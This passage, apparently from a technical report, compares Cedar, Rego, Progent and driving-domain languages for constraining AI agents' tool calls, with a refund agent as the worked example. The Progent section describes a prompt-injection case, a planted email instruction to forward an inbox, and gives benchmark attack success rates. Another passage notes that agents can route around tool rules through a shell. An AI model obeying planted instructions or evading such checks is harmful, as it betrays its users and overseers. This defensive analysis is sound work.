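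Cedar's treatment of errors is less reassuring because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores a policy whose evaluation fails. This is harmless for a permit, but ignoring a forbid can let a request through. One Cloud Please, a blog about cloud computing, gives the example of a forbid policy that tested whether a call came from the administrators' network. For calls from elsewhere, the application left this information out instead of recording it as false. The test caused an error, so the engine skipped the forbid policy and a permit let the call through. The shop's currency policy has the same weakness if the refund tool treats the currency as optional. The validator would catch this if someone ran it with a schema that marks the currency as optional.

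The order in which the engine evaluates policies does not affect the result. This also lets it skip policies that cannot matter. Cedar can index policies by the principal and resource named in their scopes. For each request, it then looks up only policies whose scopes name the requester, the resource or one of their ancestors, or leave these unspecified. Cutler and colleagues proved that this lookup never omits a policy that could have matched. Indexing does little for the shop's permit policy, which names John in a `when` clause and not in its scope.

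### What Cedar leaves out

Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, wanted a language that was expressive, fast, safe and analysable. They acknowledge that expressiveness conflicts with the other three aims, and much of the design consists of things they decided not to include:

- Cedar has no general loops, and a policy cannot write data or contact another system. Evaluation therefore always ends, and the same policies, data and request always give the same decision.
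- It has no null value. Reading an attribute that doesn't exist causes an error, because the designers did not want to repeat what they call a "billion dollar mistake".
- Text matching is limited to a wildcard. A policy can test whether an address ends in the shop's domain, but it cannot use a regular expression.
- In the 2024 design, a policy can add and subtract whole numbers but can multiply only by a constant, so it cannot multiply a price by a quantity.
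- A policy can test membership of a set or a group, but it cannot search through records and add them up. To enforce the limit of 2,000 dollars in 24 hours, the shop has to calculate the running total elsewhere and supply it with the request.

In return, software can translate any valid policy into a formula for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true and, if so, gives an example. The designers proved by hand that the translation is exact, so a solver comparing two policy sets finds every difference and reports no false ones. On the 2024 examples, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. AWS has built the Cedar Analysis tool on this method.

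Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used it to prove that forbids override permits and that Cedar denies requests by default. They then ran the production code and the model on large numbers of random inputs and compared the answers, which exposed nearly two dozen bugs. These checks don't catch mistakes in a user's policies, such as a shop writing 5,000 instead of 500. According to Cedar's security notes, the people who write the policies are responsible for their correctness.

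### Rego and its evaluation model

OPA works on two sets of structured data, `input` and `data`, and has no built-in concept of a principal or a refund. `input` describes the current case. `data` holds information, such as a list of employees, that the operator loads beforehand and can update separately. Rego rules derive new values from these, and the calling program requests one of those values by name.

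Rego is inspired by Datalog, a query language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and each rule states that something is true if certain other things are true. Every line in a rule's body must be true for the rule to hold, but if several rules share a name, only one of them has to hold. An author can use a variable without assigning it a value, and OPA then looks for values that make the body true.

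Here is the refund rule again, this time in Rego:

```rego
package shop.refunds

default decision := {"decision": "deny"}

dollar_refund_for_john if {
  input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
  input.args.currency == "USD"
  input.runtimeContext.username == "John"
}

decision := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  dollar_refund_for_john
  input.args.amount <= 500
}
```

For a refund of 120 dollars, the gateway sends the tool's name, its arguments and the username as `input`, and requests the value of `decision`. All three lines of the helper rule are true and 120 is at most 500, so OPA returns the object containing "allow". For 650 dollars, the helper rule is still true, but 650 is more than 500. No other rule gives `decision` a value, so OPA returns the default written by the policy's author, which contains "deny". Without that default, OPA would return no value, and the calling program would have to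 determine how to handle the missing result.

OPA version 1, which was still unreleased when Manor (2024) surveyed policy languages, requires the keyword `if` before the body of a Rego rule. Many published examples, including some written for AI agents, use the older syntax without `if` and need a small correction before they run on a current engine.

### What Rego's freedom gives and costs

The most obvious gain for an agent is a third answer. A supervisor can approve a refund of 650 dollars, so the shop would rather pause the call than refuse it. In Rego, this takes one more rule:

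```rego
decision := {"decision": "requires-approval",
             "reason": "refund above 500 dollars"} if {
  dollar_refund_for_john
  input.args.amount > 500
}
```

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so an organization that uses it has to build the approval step outside the engine, for example by checking the identifiers of the forbid policies that caused a denial. Rego authors can also use regular expressions, add up earlier payments, or fetch data from another service during evaluation. They can define their own precedence rules, for example so that a rule from head office overrides one from a branch.

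Rego's flexibility also causes problems. The language has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so every organisation invents its own conventions, which a reader has to learn before judging a rule. Precedence must also be defined explicitly. If two rules give `decision` different values for the same input, OPA reports an error, whereas in Cedar a forbid overrides a permit. A Rego rule that queries another service may also give different results for the same request at different times.

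Cutler and colleagues add that small changes to a Rego rule can have surprising effects on its running time, which is exponential in the worst case. They also argue that a tool to compare Rego policies would be hard to build, since no program can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. They list recursive rules among Rego's features, but OPA rejects a rule that depends on itself, so an author who wants to follow a chain of nested teams has to call a built-in graph function. Their broader point still holds, because Rego has too many functions for the exact analysis that Cedar allows.

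This criticism comes from the makers of a competitor, and Styra, the company that created OPA, has published its own comparisons. *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* objects that Cedar offers an official library only for Rust. Egan, in *OPA vs Cedar (Amazon Verified Permissions)*, argues that comparing the languages in isolation misses the point, because an organisation also has to package, distribute, enforce and audit its policies. This argument seems fair for a company that already uses OPA to check its servers and deployments and can treat its agents as one more client. It matters less for the shop, which has four conditions and no existing policies.

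### Speed

Cutler and colleagues also timed Cedar against Rego and OpenFGA, an open-source system that grants access through relations between users and objects. They wrote the permissions of three sample applications in all three languages: a file-sharing service like Google Drive, a code-hosting service like GitHub, and a shared to-do list. For each data point they generated 200 random sets of data with 500 requests each, and checked that the engines agreed on every answer. By median time, Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. The times for the file-sharing service, in microseconds, show how each engine coped with growing data:

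| Engine | Median, 5 entities of each type | Median, 50 of each type | Slowest 1 per cent took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar 3.0.1 | 4 | 5 | under 10 at all sizes |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283, rising to 3,012 |
| Rego (OPA 0.61.0) | 76 | 676 | 391, rising to 1,933 |

These 2024 results are for versions that newer ones have since replaced. All three applications depend heavily on nested groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego must compute with its graph function. When an application computes the nested memberships in advance, Rego scales much better as data grows, but part of the authorisation logic is then outside the policy. The refund rule involves no groups, so the ratios probably exaggerate the difference the shop would see.

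The difference in speed hardly matters for agents. Even Rego's 676 microseconds is less than a thousandth of a second, and a language model takes far longer to write the tool call. The figures also leave out network time, which is likely to account for most of the delay if the engine runs on another machine. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives a less precise figure from application developers, who report that decisions typically take under a millisecond. Speed would be a reason to choose Cedar if one gateway served a very large number of agents, or if the policies had to search large hierarchies of files and teams.

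### Security comparisons

In 2024, AWS hired the security firm Trail of Bits to compare Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA. Trail of Bits described a generic system that relies on a policy language, listed the threats to it, and assessed how much each language's features reduce each threat. *Comparative Assessment via Threat Model*, a post on a forum for security practitioners, welcomed this as a new use of threat modelling, which engineers normally apply to one system at a time. The method suits the question quite well, because many authorisation failures come from mistakes that a language lets its users make. But a threat model is an argument about what could go wrong and contains no measurements.

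The consultancy Doyensec tested Cedar and Rego with funding from the access-control company Teleport. Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes 27 test cases that run each engine in its own container and compare the outcome with an expected result. Rego failed 18 of the 27 and Cedar failed four. Doyensec and Teleport conclude that Rego is expressive but error-prone, and that Cedar is safe and predictable but less flexible outside ordinary access control.

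The totals are a poor guide to how much safer Cedar is. Sixteen of the results for the two engines are predictions, nine of them for Cedar. Several cases test the dangers of a feature, such as regular expressions or network access, and Cedar is marked "not applicable" because it lacks the feature. Rego fails a test of set operations with 1,000 sets but passes with 10,000 and 100,000, which suggests a problem in the test. The table also includes Teleport's own engine. Doyensec and Teleport advise against using the results to rank engines, and recommend them for tracking one engine from version to version.

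Individual test cases are more useful to someone writing rules for an agent. One requires deny rules to hold even when an error occurs during evaluation. Rego failed it, and Doyensec predicted that Cedar would too, which is consistent with the One Cloud Please example, where Cedar skipped a forbid policy. Rego also failed two cases in which a rule refers to a value that doesn't exist, while Cedar passed both. So rules written for either engine still need to be tested with missing facts.

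### Connecting the rules to an agent

AWS made Cedar available for agents on a large scale with Policy, a feature of AgentCore. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release on 3 March 2026, in thirteen of the company's regions. Security staff attach a set of policies to a gateway, and the agent's own code stays as it is. The four parts of a Cedar request correspond to parts of a tool call:

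| Cedar | AgentCore | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user in the login token, whose details become tags | John |
| Action | One tool | `issue_refund` |
| Resource | The gateway | The shop's gateway |
| Context | The arguments of the call | Amount and currency |

AgentCore generates the Cedar schema from tool descriptions provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, so nobody has to write the schema by hand. If a policy mentions a tool or an argument that doesn't exist, validation fails before the policy takes effect. The drawback is that the tools' developers also decide what policies can check. For example, the shop's policy can't check the currency of a refund unless the refund tool has an argument for it.

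AgentCore also uses the policies to shorten the list of tools an agent sees. When an agent requests the list, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policies forbid regardless of the arguments. A model can still guess a hidden tool's name or read it in a planted message, so AWS slightly overstates the effect when it argues that a model cannot attempt to call a tool it doesn't know about. The gateway would refuse such a call anyway, so the practical benefit is that the agent wastes less effort on calls that are bound to fail.

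Deployers can connect agents to OPA through a ready-made package or a service of their own. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* documents a package for a popular agent-building toolkit. Before each tool call, the package sends OPA the tool's name, its arguments, the conversation so far and facts about the session. Depending on OPA's decision, the call runs, the model receives a refusal, or the agent pauses until a person decides. The developer can compile the policy into the agent's program to avoid a network call. Running OPA as a separate server instead lets several agents share one policy and pick up changes immediately. Other gateways can also send each tool call as structured data to an OPA server running beside them.

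If OPA is unreachable or crashes, the package denies the call. If OPA works but no rule matches, the package treats the answer as "not applicable" and runs the tool, so a call can go through because somebody forgot to write a rule for it. The shop's Rego policy prevents this by defaulting to "deny". For tools that an agent discovers while running, the package has a wrapper that sends every unmatched call to a person.

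Tools that can do almost anything are awkward for both languages. If a rule blocks the tool that publishes code but the agent can also run shell commands, the agent can publish the code through the shell without triggering the rule. AI SDK breaks the command down into the action it would perform, applies the same rule to that action, and denies any command it cannot analyze. The policy still evaluates only the description of a call, so a tool that does more than its arguments suggest needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage.

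### Progent and policies that change with the task

The shop's rules are the same for every customer. A personal assistant is harder to limit, because sending an email is the purpose of one task and a sign of an attack in another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a policy language for agents whose permissions must change with the task.

A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can use comparisons, lists and regular expressions, but they cannot refer to the user, so the part of the refund rule about John has no equivalent. The rest is short:

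```
forbid issue_refund when { 500 < amount },
  fallback return "A supervisor must approve this refund."
```

The new element is the fallback, which can stop the agent, ask the user or, as here, return a message that helps the agent find another way to finish its work. Otherwise, Progent evaluates calls much as Cedar does. It checks the forbid rules for the tool, then the allow rules, and blocks a call that matches neither.

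When the user sets a task, a language model writes a policy that allows only the tools and arguments the task seems to need, and it proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the policy has to be expanded to allow these actions. But an attacker has planted an instruction in one of those emails to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and wants the policy expanded to allow that too.

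Progent uses an SMT solver to separate the two kinds of change. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows nothing that the old one refused, and Progent adopts it automatically. Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. An attacker who fools the model that writes the policies can therefore still propose a new permission, but cannot add it without that approval.

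In Progent, an organisation can add generic policies, which stay fixed and take priority over the ones written for a task. The difference between a permit and a prohibition matters even more here than in Cedar, because Progent checks a call against the task's policy if no generic rule matches it. If the shop wrote only "allow refunds up to 500", a refund of 650 would match no generic rule, and a policy written by a language model would determine whether it was allowed. To block that refund, the shop has to write "forbid refunds above 500". Shi and colleagues state that the combined policies never allow more than the generic one does, but this doesn't follow from their algorithm. The algorithm does ensure that a call the generic policy expressly forbids stays forbidden.

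The Progent paper tests its system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads. When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed its ordinary tasks about as often as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the remaining failures there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very close to those of legitimate ones.

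In these headline tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the improvement came from how well the model wrote and revised the rules. The first draft of the rules, without updates, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. Refusing all expansions gave slightly better security than approving them all, and using a human reviewer cut successful attacks to zero. Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. These results are encouraging, but they come from benchmarks with known attacks and from a model that is now old. The solver's guarantee would still hold against a cleverer attacker, but only to the extent that the approver is careful.

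Progent does not protect against attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, a planted review could persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product among several valid ones, and every tool call would be legitimate. Most of Progent's rules would translate directly into Cedar, apart from the regular expressions, so Shi and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they consider existing policy languages, including Cedar, unsuited to the changing behaviour of agents. Cedar lacks Progent's procedure for rewriting the rules during a task, but a developer could build one on top of it.

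Later work on policies written by language models has turned to Cedar. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) starts from written requirements, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves a formal version of each one separately. A model then writes the policy, Cedar's tools check it against the approved requirements, and any failure goes back to the model with a counterexample. In 178 of 200 test cases, the final policy allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy, compared with 132 when the same model wrote policies directly. The other 22 policies passed the checks but still differed from the reference, so the result depends on whether the approved requirements match what the organisation meant.

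## Declaring attributes with types and units

The rule "refunds of at most 500" is incomplete without a unit. Whoever writes an operating envelope must therefore declare each attribute before writing any conditions, giving its name, the type of its values, the unit of any quantity, and the values that make sense. This is a short job for the refund agent. If software can read the declarations, it can reject a rule that expects the currency "UDS", which may go live if the declarations exist only in somebody's head.

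The table compares what an author can declare in the OpenODD concept, in ASAM's scenario language OpenSCENARIO DSL, in a Cedar schema and in Rego.

| | Fixed lists of values | Ranges | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenODD concept | Enumerations | Optional part of a declaration | Part of a declaration |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | Enumerations, which authors can extend | Range types that include both ends | Part of every physical value |
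| Cedar schema | Enumerated entity types | None | Only for durations |
| Rego | Conditions in the rules | Conditions in the rules | Functions that read a few suffixes |

### Rain and rainfall rate

OpenODD's concept paper puts rain in one tree and rainfall rate in another, whose entries ASAM calls parameters. Wind speed is also a parameter, and its value is a floating-point number in metres per second. Rainfall rate is in millimetres per hour and has three classes: light rain below 2.5, moderate rain from 2.5 to 7.6, and heavy rain above 7.6. A rain gauge reading can then show whether a road is outside an ODD that excludes heavy rain.

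The separation works only if everyone uses the same declaration. An example elsewhere in the paper defines light rain as a rate below 5 millimetres an hour with droplets smaller than 1 millimetre. A drizzle of 4 millimetres an hour is light rain by this definition but moderate rain by the other, so an ODD limited to "light rain" would include it only under this definition.

In the second trial syntax, an author declares a quantity with a `MEASURE` statement:

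```
MEASURE rainfall TYPE float UNITS mm/hr
```

The author can add a minimum and maximum after `RANGE` and a value after `DEFAULT`. Unlike a limit in the ODD, a range in the vocabulary is meant to catch invalid rules. A rainfall range of 0 to 300 covers any weather that anyone is likely to meet, but it lets a checker reject a rule about rainfall below minus 5.

The statement was still rough. Its definition allows only `numeric` and `enum` as types, so a parser that followed it would reject the example's `float`. The example also attaches the unit to `rainfall`, the name of the concept, but under the paper's own principle the unit belongs to the rainfall rate.

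### A speed below 60

One of ASAM's requirements for the language makes units compulsory for everything except unitless ratios. The paper's section on conventions is more lenient and applies SI units when a value has no unit, so a speed given without one is in metres per second. It also lists other units that authors may state explicitly, such as km/h, but restricts them to signs and speed indications. The examples use millimetres per hour and degrees Celsius, although neither is on the list.

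An example about heavy rain then omits the unit:

```
SUITABLE rain.heavy WHEN speed < 60
```

The version in the other trial syntax includes `kph`, so the project group clearly meant kilometres per hour. Under the compulsory rule, the line above is an error. Under the SI default it is valid, and the limit becomes

60 m/s × 3.6 = 216 km/h.

The ODD would then include driving at 200 km/h in heavy rain, unless some other condition ruled it out. A person reviewing the file would almost certainly read the line as 60 km/h and approve it, while a program that applied the default would read it as 216 km/h. An error message would be better than the default, because somebody would then have to fill in the unit.

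A temperature limit can fail in the opposite direction. The paper's definition of "too cold" in the second syntax is `ambient_temperature < -20`, and a separate `MEASURE` line sets the unit to Celsius. If someone copied the definition into another file without that line, the SI default would make the threshold minus 20 kelvins, which is below absolute zero. No weather could then count as too cold, so the ODD would have no lower temperature limit.

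The declared unit also has to apply to measurements. Suppose an ODD limits speed to 60 km/h, but the vehicle reports metres per second and the monitor compares the bare numbers. At 120 km/h the reading is 33.3, which is less than 60, so the monitor reports no violation. Tools can also drop units in translation, as VeriODD does when it converts "12 m" to a bare integer.

### Units as part of the value

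According to ASAM's *Types*, OpenSCENARIO DSL is statically typed, so software can work out and check the type of every expression before running anything. Speed is a physical type, and any value of a physical type must include its unit, so a speed has to be written as `60kph`, not `60`. In OpenSCENARIO 1.2, most such values were ordinary floating-point numbers, and ASAM mapped them to physical types for version 2.0.

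The definition of a unit contains the exponents of the seven SI base units and of the radian, together with a factor and an offset. Speed has the exponent 1 for metres and −1 for seconds. All units of a physical type share the same exponents, so software can convert each of them to the base unit with one formula:

base value = value × factor + offset

For 60 km/h, the factor is 0.277777778 and the offset is zero, which gives 16.67 metres per second. Temperature conversions also need the offset. For 68 degrees Fahrenheit, 68 × 0.555555556 + 255.372222222 gives 293.15 kelvins, or 20 degrees Celsius. Software can also use the exponents to check calculations. Dividing 5 metres by 2 seconds gives a speed, but adding metres to seconds has no valid type.

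Exponents identify a quantity's dimension but not its role. ASAM's *Physical types and structs*, which lists the standard library's types, includes millimetres per hour as a unit of speed. A rule that compared a car's speed with the rate of rainfall would therefore pass the type check. The library abbreviates the unit as `mmph`, one letter away from `mph`, so a typo could change a limit of 60 miles an hour to 60 millimetres an hour, which would still be a valid speed.

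The larger problem for someone who deploys agents is that the library's sixteen scalar types, which range from length to amount of substance, include none for money, data or the number of things. An agent's limits usually concern sums of money, megabytes, messages sent or records deleted. The refund agent would need only one of the sixteen types, time. Users can define further types, but only from the same base units, and units such as metres, kilograms and seconds cannot be combined to express money. The OPC Foundation, another standards body, which works on data exchange in industrial automation, added an extra exponent for countable things to its own model of units.

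### Whole numbers and decimals in Cedar

A Cedar schema gives each attribute a name and a type and marks whether it is optional, but it can't specify a range or a unit. Cedar's *Human-readable schema format* declares a person's height and a photo's file size as `Long`, so a policy author has to find out elsewhere whether the height is in centimetres or inches. Defining `type Dollars = Long` and `type Cents = Long` makes the schema easier to read, but the validator still allows a rule to compare one with the other because both names are aliases for the same type.

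Time is the exception, because Cedar has a separate type for durations. An author can write `duration("2h30m")`, and although Cedar stores this as a number of milliseconds, a rule can't use it as an ordinary whole number.

For an agent on AgentCore, the tool's developer chooses the types when describing the tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of JSON data. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway translates them into Cedar types automatically:

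| JSON Schema | Cedar | A comparison that validates |
|---|---|---|
| string | String | `context.input.currency == "USD"` |
| integer | Long | `context.input.amount <= 500` |
| boolean | Bool | `context.input.damaged == true` |
| number | Decimal | `context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("500.0"))` |

Whether a tool's description declares an attribute as an integer or a number determines which rules are valid. In Cedar, `<` and `<=` work only on whole numbers, and `lessThan` and `lessThanOrEqual` work only on decimals. Using the wrong kind causes an error both in validation and when the engine evaluates the policy. If the refund tool's developer changes the amount from integer to number so that refunds can include cents, the shop's rule `context.input.amount <= 500` stops being valid. An engine that ran the old rule anyway would skip it because of the error, and if the rule was a `forbid`,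 the limit would no longer be enforced.

By contrast, when a policy tests whether the number 5 equals the text "5", Cedar returns false without an error. Only the validator rejects the comparison.

Cedar decimals can have at most four digits after the point, which is enough for dollars and cents but not for a price of 0.12345 dollars per unit. The constructor also requires a decimal point, so `decimal("500")` is an error and `decimal("500.0")` is correct. AWS's *Common policy patterns* gives examples with whole numbers, text and lists but none with decimals, so policy authors who need decimals have to find these rules in Cedar's own documentation.

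In a March 2026 test described in chaosreload's blog post *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), the refund tool declares its amount as a number and a policy permits amounts below 1,000. A call with the amount 500.0 went through, but a call with 500 produced an evaluation error because the gateway read it as a whole number and the policy required a decimal. Many programs write the two values identically in JSON, so an agent could succeed with a refund of 499.99 dollars and fail with one of exactly 500. This is one person's test of one version, and AWS may have changed the behaviour since. A shop can repeat the test before launch by sending a few whole-dollar amounts through its gateway.

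In the same test, a refund of minus 100 dollars passed the policy because minus 100 is below 1,000. The amount had the right type, but no declared range required it to be positive. In OpenODD's trial syntax, a range in the `MEASURE` statement could have set this requirement once for all rules, whereas in Cedar the author has to add a condition to the policy.

Whole cents are probably the best choice for the shop. The type is then `Long`, the ordinary comparison signs work, and a refund of 449.99 dollars is written as 44999. Cedar's arithmetic operators work only on whole numbers, so a policy can add a delivery charge to a refund if the amounts are in cents, but not if they are decimals. Developers who generate a schema for their own Cedar engine can choose whether Cedar's generator turns a JSON number into a `Long` or a decimal, an option AgentCore lacks.

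Lists of permitted values are harder to declare on AgentCore than in Cedar. Cedar has had enumerated entity types since version 4.3. The schema lists every member of such a type, and the validator rejects a policy that names any other member. But AgentCore generates its schema from the tools, and it gives a currency that arrives as a JSON string the type `String`. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* adds that tool descriptions for Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, cannot list permitted values. The policy therefore has to contain the list, as in `["USD"].contains(context.input.currency)`.

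Text comparison is case-sensitive, so this condition does not match "usd". In a permit policy, this is inconvenient but safe. However, a policy that forbids refunds when the currency equals "EUR" does not block refunds in "eur".

The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the July 2026 release of MCP lets tool developers write richer JSON Schema descriptions, which can include lists and ranges. JSON Schema has no keyword for units, so the release doesn't settle how to declare them.

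### What Rego can parse

Rego works with ordinary JSON values, so an amount of 500 is just a number with no unit. Type declarations are optional. If a policy author gives Open Policy Agent a JSON Schema for the `input` document, its type checker catches rules that refer to fields missing from the schema. Open Policy Agent's *Enhanced Type Checking for OPA with JSON Schema Annotations* describes an extension to several schemas, including ones for the `data` document. For authors without a schema, Open Policy Agent's *Type checking your Rego policies with JSON Schema in OPA* suggests generating one from a sample file. This is quick, but a schema generated from a single refund of 450 dollars cannot show which arguments are optional or that some refunds include cents.

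Rego also has two functions for parsing units, but neither covers speeds, temperatures or currencies. Open Policy Agent's *Units* describes `units.parse`, which turns text such as "10G" or "1500m" into a number by applying the prefix. The "m" stands for "milli", so "1500m" becomes 1.5, and a rule author who passes in "500m" to mean 500 metres gets 0.5. The other function, `units.parse_bytes`, converts text giving a data size into a number of bytes.

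The two functions also parse the same text differently. In `units.parse`, a lowercase "m" means a thousandth and an uppercase "M" means a million. `units.parse_bytes` ignores case and makes the "b" for bytes optional, so it converts "4m" to 4,000,000, while `units.parse` converts it to 0.004. Both return plain numbers without units, so a rule can compare bytes with dollars by mistake.

### 450 dollars, cents or yen

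In AWS's *Policy Overview*, an agent calls a refund tool with the amount 450, and the policy sets a limit of 500 without a unit. In a related tutorial, AWS declares the amount as an integer and puts "in dollars" in the argument's description. The model can read that description when it fills in the call, but the resulting Cedar type is still `Long`, which has no unit.

The number 450 passes the check whatever it stands for. The table uses an exchange rate of 150 yen to the dollar, chosen for easy arithmetic.

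| The tool takes | 450 is worth | A limit of 500 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 450 dollars | 500 dollars |
| Cents | 4.50 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Yen | 3 dollars | 3.33 dollars |

If the shop writes a limit of 500, meaning dollars, for a tool that takes cents, it will probably notice the mistake on the first day, because an ordinary refund of 120 dollars arrives as 12,000 and the gateway denies it. The opposite mistake is much worse. If a policy author writes a limit of 50,000, thinking the tool takes cents when it takes dollars, the agent can refund 50,000 dollars on a single order. Legitimate refunds still work, so nobody has a reason to look at the policy until after the money is lost.

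Confusion between currencies can be just as expensive. If the shop expands to Japan and a customer is owed 450 yen, an agent that enters 450 in a tool that pays dollars will send 150 times too much, and the payment will still be within the limit. The attribute's name may not show the currency either. In Zenn's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policyを試してみた*, a Japanese tutorial on the same AWS feature, a tool for ordering office supplies also has an argument called `amount`, but it is in yen, and the policy permits less than 5,000. Copying that limit to AWS's refund tool would raise it from about 33 dollars to 5,000.

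### Where to put the unit

The easiest remedy is to put the unit in the attribute's name. In the documentation for Cedar's schema generator (2025), one tool has an argument called `hours_needed`, and the shop could call its amount `amount_usd_cents`. The engine still receives a whole number, but a reviewer who reads `amount_usd_cents <= 500` has a fair chance of noticing that the limit is five dollars. The name also helps if the tool's developer switches from dollars to cents and renames the argument, because every policy that uses the old name then fails validation. If the name stayed `amount`, those policies would still pass validation, but their limits would now be in cents.

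A shop with several currencies would need a separate argument for each, which soon becomes awkward. It could instead combine the amount and the currency in a record. On its own Cedar server, the shop could declare:

```cedar
entity Currency enum ["USD", "EUR", "JPY"];
type Money = { minor_units: Long, currency: Currency };
```

Here `minor_units` means the smallest unit of the currency, such as the cent. Yen have no smaller unit in use, so 450 yen is written as 450. A policy would then require both `context.refund.currency == Currency::"USD"` and `context.refund.minor_units <= 50000`. Cedar doesn't connect the two fields, so an author who forgets the currency condition still gets a valid policy, but it permits refunds of up to 50,000 minor units in any currency, which is 500 dollars or 50,000 yen.

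A true unit type, like the physical types in OpenSCENARIO DSL, would make that omission impossible, since a limit of 500 without a unit would not be a valid amount of money. It would convert dollars to cents automatically, but not dollars to yen, because a unit definition has one fixed conversion factor and exchange rates change. The sensible design would treat each currency as a separate dimension, so that comparing dollars with yen is an error, like comparing metres with seconds. A shop that needed the conversion would do it before the policy check and record the rate. None of the four languages offers such a type for money.

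| Mistake | Unit in the name | Record of amount and currency | Unit type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author writes 500, meaning dollars, where the tool takes cents | A reviewer may notice | A reviewer may notice, if the field name gives the unit | Checker rejects the bare number |
| The author forgets to check the currency | Cannot arise, with one currency per argument | Missed | Checker rejects the comparison |
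| The agent sends 450 yen, labelled as yen, to a rule about dollars | No room for the label | Engine refuses, if the policy checks the currency | Engine or checker refuses |
| The agent sends 450 yen labelled as dollars | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If a shop refunds only in dollars, a clear name and an amount in whole cents are enough, and the change takes almost no work. The record becomes worthwhile when the shop adds a second currency. Either way, declaring the fields helps only if the rules use them, and some machine-generated policies search the call's JSON as text instead.

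All three remedies miss the mislabelled yen because the value is well formed but false. To catch it, the shop has to compare the currency in the call with the order's currency in its own database, where the model cannot change it.

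## Combining conditions, setting defaults and handling missing values

Once an author has declared the attributes, the operating envelope needs rules that combine them. Operating domain languages and policy languages combine conditions with nearly the same logic, so a single rule is fairly easy to translate. They differ more in how they handle cases the rules don't cover, such as when the author left out a situation or a request is missing a field.

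### The shared operators

All three languages can compare values and join the results. The OpenODD column uses the first trial syntax.

| | OpenODD concept | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | `a and b` | `a && b` | Two lines in one rule |
| At least one holds | `a or b` | A double vertical bar, or two permits | Two rules with the same name |
| Does not hold | `!a` | `!a`, or an `unless` clause | `not a` |
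| Value is in a list | `x in [p, q]` | `[p, q].contains(x)` | `x in [p, q]` |
| If a, then b | `a => b` | `if a then b else true` | No operator |

ASAM's list of built-in operators omits the arrow, although its examples depend on it. In principle, the arrow isn't needed, because "if a, then b" means the same as "not a, or b".

Cedar can group conditions differently from how a policy's writer intended. One Cloud Please gives the example `if resource.owner == principal then true else false && resource.isRestricted == false`, which was meant to give owners access only to unrestricted resources. Cedar treats the `&&` as part of the `else` branch, so owners get access even to restricted resources. Putting parentheses around `if resource.owner == principal then true else false` fixes this.

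A common mistake in Rego is using negation incorrectly over a list. Suppose the shop wants to refund only orders that contain no gift cards. A rule that checks for some item with `item.type != "gift card"` is true if any item is not a gift card, so an order with a book and a gift card passes. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* recommends `every`, which requires the condition to hold for each item. However, `every` is also true for an empty list, so a refund request that lists no items would pass.

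### An operating domain as a set

ASAM requires every situation to be either inside the ODD or outside it, which makes an ODD a set of situations. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines this set mathematically. Each attribute has a data type D, the set of values it can take, and the operational domain contains every combination of those values:

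OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

This is broader than ISO's operational domain, which covers only the conditions where people may use the system. In Shakeri's example, the road is a motorway, a regional road or a rural road, and pedestrians are present or absent. That gives 3 × 2 = 6 situations:

| | Pedestrians present | Pedestrians absent |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Outside | Inside |
| Regional road | Outside | Outside |
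| Rural road | Outside | Outside |

The ODD is a subset of the OD, and a specification selects it with a finite list of statements. Here the statements "road type = motorway" and "pedestrians = false", joined by AND, select one of the six situations. Adding speed as a real number makes the domain infinite but adds only one statement to the specification. Shakeri words that statement as "up to speed of 60 km/h" but formalizes it as speed < 60, which excludes 60 itself, the same slip AWS makes with the 500-dollar refund.

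With these definitions, monitoring means evaluating the specification on the current situation:

COD ∈ ODD ⇔ Spec(COD) = true

Shakeri's grammar has only comparisons, NOT and AND, and the paper leaves conditional statements to future work. But the grammar can already express them, because "if a, then b" is equivalent to ¬(a ∧ ¬b). A more serious gap is that a statement can refer only to the values at one moment.

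Vatsa and colleagues similarly define the meaning of a Cedar policy as the set of requests it permits, out of all those the schema makes possible. An ODD and a policy are therefore both sets, although an ODD describes competence and a policy grants authority.

### One rule in three languages

One of ASAM's examples limits a vehicle to 80 km/h in general and to 40 km/h in heavy fog. With v for the speed, the rule is:

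(v ≤ 80) ∧ (heavy fog ⇒ v ≤ 40)

The first trial syntax follows the formula closely:

```
keep(speed <= 80kph)
keep(weather.fog == heavy_fog => speed <= 40kph)
```

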